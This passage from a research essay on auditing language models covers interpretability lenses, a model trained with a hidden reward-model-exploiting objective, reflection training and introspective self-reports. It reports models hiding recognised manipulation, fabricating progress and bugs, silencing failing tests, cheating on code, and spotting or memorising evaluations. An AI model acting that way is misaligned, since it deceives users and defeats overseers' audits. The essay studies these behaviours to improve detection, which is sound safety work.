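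This is better evidence than the model later answering "no" to "Are these emails real?" It indicates that the model represented the scenario as artificial before it acted, and that this affected what it did. However, the removed directions also included ones for general words such as "experiment", so removing them may have disrupted more than the model's recognition of a test.

The lens can also help to identify misreporting. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, the model searched for recent research on interpretability, and an auditing program returned invented results, including a claim that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. While the model was reading these results, the lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model had apparently recognised the results as an attempt to manipulate it, but it didn't tell the user. Its reply ignored them and described progress it had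 made up.

A blank reading is much harder to interpret. The lens shows little of use in roughly the first third of the layers, and in later ones it sometimes lists nonsensical words. It lists concepts without showing how they are related, so "fake" could refer to the emails or to something the model is planning to write. The line lengths also show that a well-practised computation can bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues caution that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might do the same.

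### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

All these tools are easier to use when the auditor already has a question in mind. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when auditors don't know what to look for. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 supposed kinds of error in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One such error was giving recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal that it was doing so. It also exploited the other five without being trained to, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

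Four teams investigated the model without being told any of this. The table shows how much work each team did before discovering that the model had information about the fictional errors. Sparse autoencoders, which Rofin and colleagues used on Gemma 2, break activations into separate features.

| What the team could use | How it made the discovery | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, training data and sparse autoencoders | Found a feature for reward-model errors | 1.5 |
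| Weights, training data and sparse autoencoders | Questioned the model, then found the same kind of feature | 31 |
| Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Questioned the model, then searched the data | 10 |
| Conversation with the model only | Did not make the discovery | more than 70 |

The fastest team was a single researcher, who gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features activated. The team without autoencoders started the model's replies with what looked like a private note about something the model should not mention, then sampled hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models and an Oxford study.

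The team that could only talk to the model failed because nobody on it thought of the right question. The documents attributed the errors to that fictional Oxford study, and the model would describe the study and list all 52 errors if asked about it directly. The model had computed the answer, kept it and could report it, so an auditor can fail even when none of the four reasons applies.

The successful teams had an advantage they might not have in a real audit, because the invented documents stated the errors outright. These made up about one in 10,000 documents in the main dataset. If a model had picked up an objective from many weak influences, there might be no such document to find. The teams' hours are also weak evidence about which tool is best, since there were just four teams and they differed in size and experience.

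Other researchers have trained models to use a particular fact while denying that they know it. Writing the start of the model's reply and reading its activations have both recovered such facts. But training rewarded those models for using the fact, just as it rewarded Marks and colleagues' model for exploiting the errors, so the necessity claim already gives a reason to expect the information to be there.

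Gurnee and colleagues later applied the Jacobian lens to the model with the hidden objective, examining its internal states just as it began to reply. Even for ordinary prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", the words "reward" and "bias" consistently appeared among the lens's top 25, but never in a version of the model without the hidden objective. The logit lens showed neither word. However, the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have had to pick them out from more ordinary ones such as "chat", "assistant" and "prompt".

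## Training a model to expect auditors' questions

An auditor's question has no weight in the query distribution unless developers train the model on it. Someone might interrupt a model during a task to ask, "Are you being honest?" The model would answer better if it had already considered the question. Its answer draws on the activations it computed while working, so training on the answer also adjusts those activations, as in pre-caching. If expected questions shape computation, the activations should change even when nobody asks.

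Developers have a growing reason to train models to expect auditors' questions, because models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how they reach their answers. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

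### Interruptions that never come

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested the prediction on Claude Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training:

1. They took 10,000 tasks that Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning (training by reward), had Haiku start on them, and cut off each transcript at a random turn. In some transcripts the model had already misbehaved, and in others it had an opportunity to.
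2. At the cut they added a question from the user, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They gave Haiku 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how its models should behave. Haiku then wrote a reflection of two to four paragraphs that applied the relevant principles to the task.
4. They deleted the principles and fine-tuned Haiku to write the same reflection from the transcript and question alone. Only the reflection counted towards the training loss.

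In one transcript, the model silenced a failing software test by making a function always return "False". The reflection called this deceptive, but the training didn't include a corrected version of the code.

The researchers then tested the model without interrupting it. One test used 27 transcripts in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and had created one itself by editing the code. Haiku had to write a short progress report. The other used 100 role-plays in which the model's instructions gave it a professional role with a hidden deceptive purpose, such as exaggerating legal risks so that clients would pay more. A language model graded the answers from 0 (open about the deception) to 1 (fully deceptive).

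| Average dishonesty score | Fabricated bugs | Deceptive roles |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Original model, ethics directions removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After reflection training, ethics directions removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The last two rows rely on the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an internal state makes a model more likely to say. After the training, "ethical", "honestly", "truth" and "constitution" appeared more often in the lens while the model was still reading the test prompts. The training had taught the model to say such words if asked, so this alone is weak evidence that its reasoning changed. The researchers therefore selected the tokens related to ethics or reflection that had increased most (176 for the first test and 63 for the second) and removed their directions from the activations.

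On the fabricated bugs, removing the directions undid 0.15 of the 0.18 improvement and didn't affect the original model. On the deceptive roles, removing them undid 0.18 of the 0.33 improvement, but it also made the original model more dishonest. With the directions removed from both models, the trained one was still 0.25 better, so by that comparison about a quarter of its advantage depended on them. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the rest came from concepts missing from their list or from changes the lens doesn't capture.

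The experiment supports the prediction, since training on one question changed the model's activations and behaviour even when nobody asked that question. It is less clear whether the model was preparing for the question. The experiment compared the trained model with the original Haiku, which had no extra training, and thousands of passages of ethical reasoning might make a model more honest wherever they appear. Comparing the trained model with one trained on the same reflections attached to unrelated transcripts would help to settle this.

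The two scores also measure somewhat different improvements. Most of the gain on fabricated bugs came from open admissions replacing reports that a careful reader could already have seen through. On the deceptive roles, the model much more often refused its hidden instructions and told the user about them. Both tests concern honesty, and the researchers don't know how broadly the method generalizes.

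### When a model stops predicting the user

Ordinary post-training provides another test. A base model learns to predict every token of a conversation, including the user's. Post-training teaches it to write the assistant's replies, so it no longer needs to predict the user's next words. The activations it computes while reading the user's message are then useful mainly for writing the reply.

Gurnee and colleagues compared a post-trained production model with its base model on a message from a user who had taken Tylenol and said "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the lens on the post-trained model listed "safe" when the dose was 1,000 milligrams, and "dangerous" and "WARNING" when it was 8,000. The lens on the base model listed words such as "pain" and "now" for both doses.

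The same pattern appeared in three small sets of prompts. In nine prompts, the user mentioned a bereavement while asking for practical help, such as preserving a late relative's letters. Both models expressed sympathy in their replies, but words such as "sorry" and "grief" tended to rank higher in the post-trained model while it was still reading. Ten prompts described hazards the user seemed unaware of. In the other seven, the user asked the model to think of something without revealing it yet, and the post-trained model's eventual choice often ranked near the top of the lens output before the model's turn began.

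The models gave similar replies, so the difference was in when the relevant concepts became reportable. The base model may have represented the danger earlier in a form the lens can't show. The researchers also chose which words to look for, and 26 prompts is a small sample. Still, we would expect this change if, once a model no longer has to predict the user, it computes what it will need for its later answers.

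Post-training also added assessments of the model's own behaviour. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared in the lens at the start of its turn. Neither word ranked highly in the base model on the same transcripts.

In another experiment, the researchers identified which of two outcomes Sonnet preferred, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then began its answer with the other choice. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet the model went on to argue for the choice it had been given in 88% of cases. When the forced opening was a factual error or an implausible preference attributed to someone else, the model argued for it only 3% of the time. Post-training can therefore put an objection into a form the model could report without leading the model to report it.

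### Teaching models to report on themselves

Models can describe some of their own tendencies without being trained to. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky economic choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. The same year, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned models to weigh the features of homes, loans and holidays in particular ways. The models could report these weights, and training them on such reports made their answers more accurate. The improvement extended to decisions the researchers had not fine-tuned the models to make.

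OpenAI's "confessions" method, also from 2025, trains a model to report its own misconduct. After answering, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. The reward for this report depends only on its honesty, and an admission doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. In scenarios unlike those used for training, the model often confessed to deception in its main answer, although training improved the honesty of its confessions only modestly.

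None of this establishes whether a report comes from the computation it describes, because a model might learn only what models like it usually do. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to predict how its answer would change if part of the prompt were removed. That part was a hint in a multiple-choice question, an instruction that framed a moral dilemma in the first or third person, or a description of the user's role in a request that the model might refuse. They got the correct explanations by running the original model with and without that part.

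The training loss had two terms:

loss = −log p(explanation) + λ · KL(original answers ‖ current answers).

The first term rewards giving the correct explanation. The second penalizes the model for answering the ordinary questions differently from before, using a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The model's answers still changed a little, so some of the explanations it had trained on no longer described its behaviour.

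For example, the original model might answer A with a hint and B without it, so the training label is that removing the hint changes the answer to B. Suppose the trained model answers B either way. If it has only learned to imitate the labels, it will still predict that removing the hint would change its answer. It will predict no change if its explanation depends on its current behaviour.

On new examples where the two explanations differed, the model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral dilemmas and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, explanations matched the original model better than the current one. The penalty's effect appeared once λ reached about 0.005.

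The researchers also copied activations from one prompt to another and measured how much this changed the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 in the one trained without it. The first model's explanations therefore seem to reuse much of the computation that produces its answers. When further training changed that model's behaviour, its explanations changed to match, without new labels.

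This is the best evidence here that training on questions about a model can do more than teach it suitable replies. But the new examples came from the same three tasks and used the same form of question. Guo and colleagues also don't fully understand when the effect occurs. They propose that the labels must stay close to the model's current behaviour during training, but some results conflicted with this when they varied the learning rate.

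*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards a model's written reasoning if a second program can use it to predict the model's answers to altered prompts. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model reads a claim about how its behaviour would change in an altered situation and answers yes or no. A much more capable model produced the training data. The paper warns that any improvement may come from copying that model's knowledge, and that a frontier model would have no more capable model to learn from.

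### Right answers without the right computation

Training a model on an auditor's question may improve its answers without changing what it represents, as with Laubrock's authorship judgments. That may satisfy an auditor if the model already represented the relevant information, but if the model had never computed it, the same training might teach it to guess from whatever happened to predict the right answer in the training examples.

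Guo and colleagues could supply correct answers because they could rerun the model with part of the prompt removed. No similar experiment directly reveals whether a model thought a conversation was a test, or whether it has a goal that nobody has thought of. Developers can train a model on questions whose answers they can check and hope that it also answers the rest honestly, but the impossibility theorem shows that correct feedback on the checkable questions doesn't guarantee that it will.

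Reflection training avoids the problem because it doesn't ask for facts about the model. Haiku was given the constitution when it wrote the target reflections, so they describe what a principled agent would consider, regardless of what Haiku had been computing. This can improve behaviour, but it may make the model harder to audit. If "honest" appears in the lens after this training, the model could be reasoning about honesty or just preparing a stock reflection.

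The benefits may also stay close to the training examples. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Gurnee and colleagues examined one such case, a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat on programming tasks. Later safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working on code as an agent. The lens still listed words such as "fake" and "secretly" at the start of the model's replies to ordinary coding requests, though less often than before the safety training.

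Some kinds of training carry over to new situations. Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that training on documents about its constitution and stories about admirable AIs improved behaviour in tests that looked nothing like them. Training on conversations in which the model advised a user on an ethical problem did too. Training directly on cases like those in one test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Teaching a model to explain why one action is better than another often worked better than only showing it good behaviour, which is a reason to be optimistic about reflection training.

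*nostalgebraist's shortform* describes two kinds of model that would pass alignment tests without being aligned. One detects when it is being evaluated and behaves accordingly, and the other has in effect memorised the test cases as exceptions. Training on auditors' questions could make both more likely, because it teaches a model what audits look like. Auditors would therefore need some questions and situations that developers had kept out of training.

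### How wide the set of questions must be

*Broadening the training set for alignment* distinguishes two ways to widen alignment training, by adding types of decision and by adding contexts in which they occur. The same distinction applies to audits. Asking "Is this a test?" in a thousand different tasks adds contexts but only one type of question, and rewording the question adds very little.

Nayebi's bound on rarely asked questions suggests that developers can't add every question they can think of. Suppose audit questions make up a tenth of all the bets an agent faces, and its overall regret is 0.01. For confident bets with γ = 0.3, the bound then constrains at most three equally common kinds of audit question. If the regret falls to 0.001, the bound constrains up to 37. Language models aren't trained on bets of this form, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly a longer list makes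 each question too rare for the bound to constrain.

But training on "Are these customers real?" could also prepare a model for "Should your colleague phone them?", because both answers depend on whether the company exists. So auditors would do better with questions that cover many distinctions than with many questions about a few. They can't choose questions to cover a distinction nobody has thought of, such as the one behind an unknown goal.

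*Broadening the training set for alignment* also warns that broader training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a system that reasons well. This makes audit questions difficult to train on, because the easiest way to know the right answer is to invent the situation. A model that learns to expect invented situations may treat real ones as invented too.

### A decisive experiment

A better test would start with 20 properties of a task that researchers can set themselves, such as whether an earlier search result had been altered or whether two emails came from the same sender. The properties should be independent of each other and irrelevant to the task, so that a model has no other reason to compute them. Researchers would train models on questions about ten of the properties and never ask about the other ten. Every group would see the same transcripts with interruptions at the same points:

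| Group | What the model learns to write after an interruption | What comparing it with the first group would show |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Correct answers about ten properties | – |
| Unrelated questions | Equally long answers about the transcript's grammar | Whether extra training and interruptions are enough |
| Shuffled answers | Answers about the same ten properties, taken from other transcripts | Whether learning how such answers sound is enough |
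| Myopic | The same as the audit group, but treating the transcript's activations as fixed | Whether the effect depends on pre-caching |

For the main measurements, researchers would use transcripts without interruptions and fit new probes in every group to activations from before a question could have come. If the audit group's answers improved but its activations held no more information about the properties than those of the other groups, training would have changed only how the model uses that information to answer. If the activations gained information about only the ten trained properties, expected questions would shape computation, but auditors would have to anticipate each question. A gain on the other ten would be evidence that the model had learned more generally to keep track of what an auditor might ask.

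The number of untrained properties matters more than the number of examples of each. If training had no effect and each untrained property was equally likely to become easier or harder to read, at least nine of ten properties would become easier only about 1% of the time. With two properties, both would become easier a quarter of the time. Each group would also need several training runs, since Zhang and Bottou's networks learned different features even when only the random seed changed.

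To study behaviour as well, researchers could make some of the properties matter to the task during testing, for example by having the model rely on a search result that might have been altered. They could also add a group trained by inoculation prompting, in which developers fine-tune a model with an explicit instruction to show the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction. *Inoculate or reflect* compares this method with reflection training.

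Finally, the researchers could fine-tune every group on a new task that changes how the models use the properties, without training them on new answers about that use. They could then ask the models how each property had affected their decisions. A model that had memorised suitable replies would keep describing its old behaviour.
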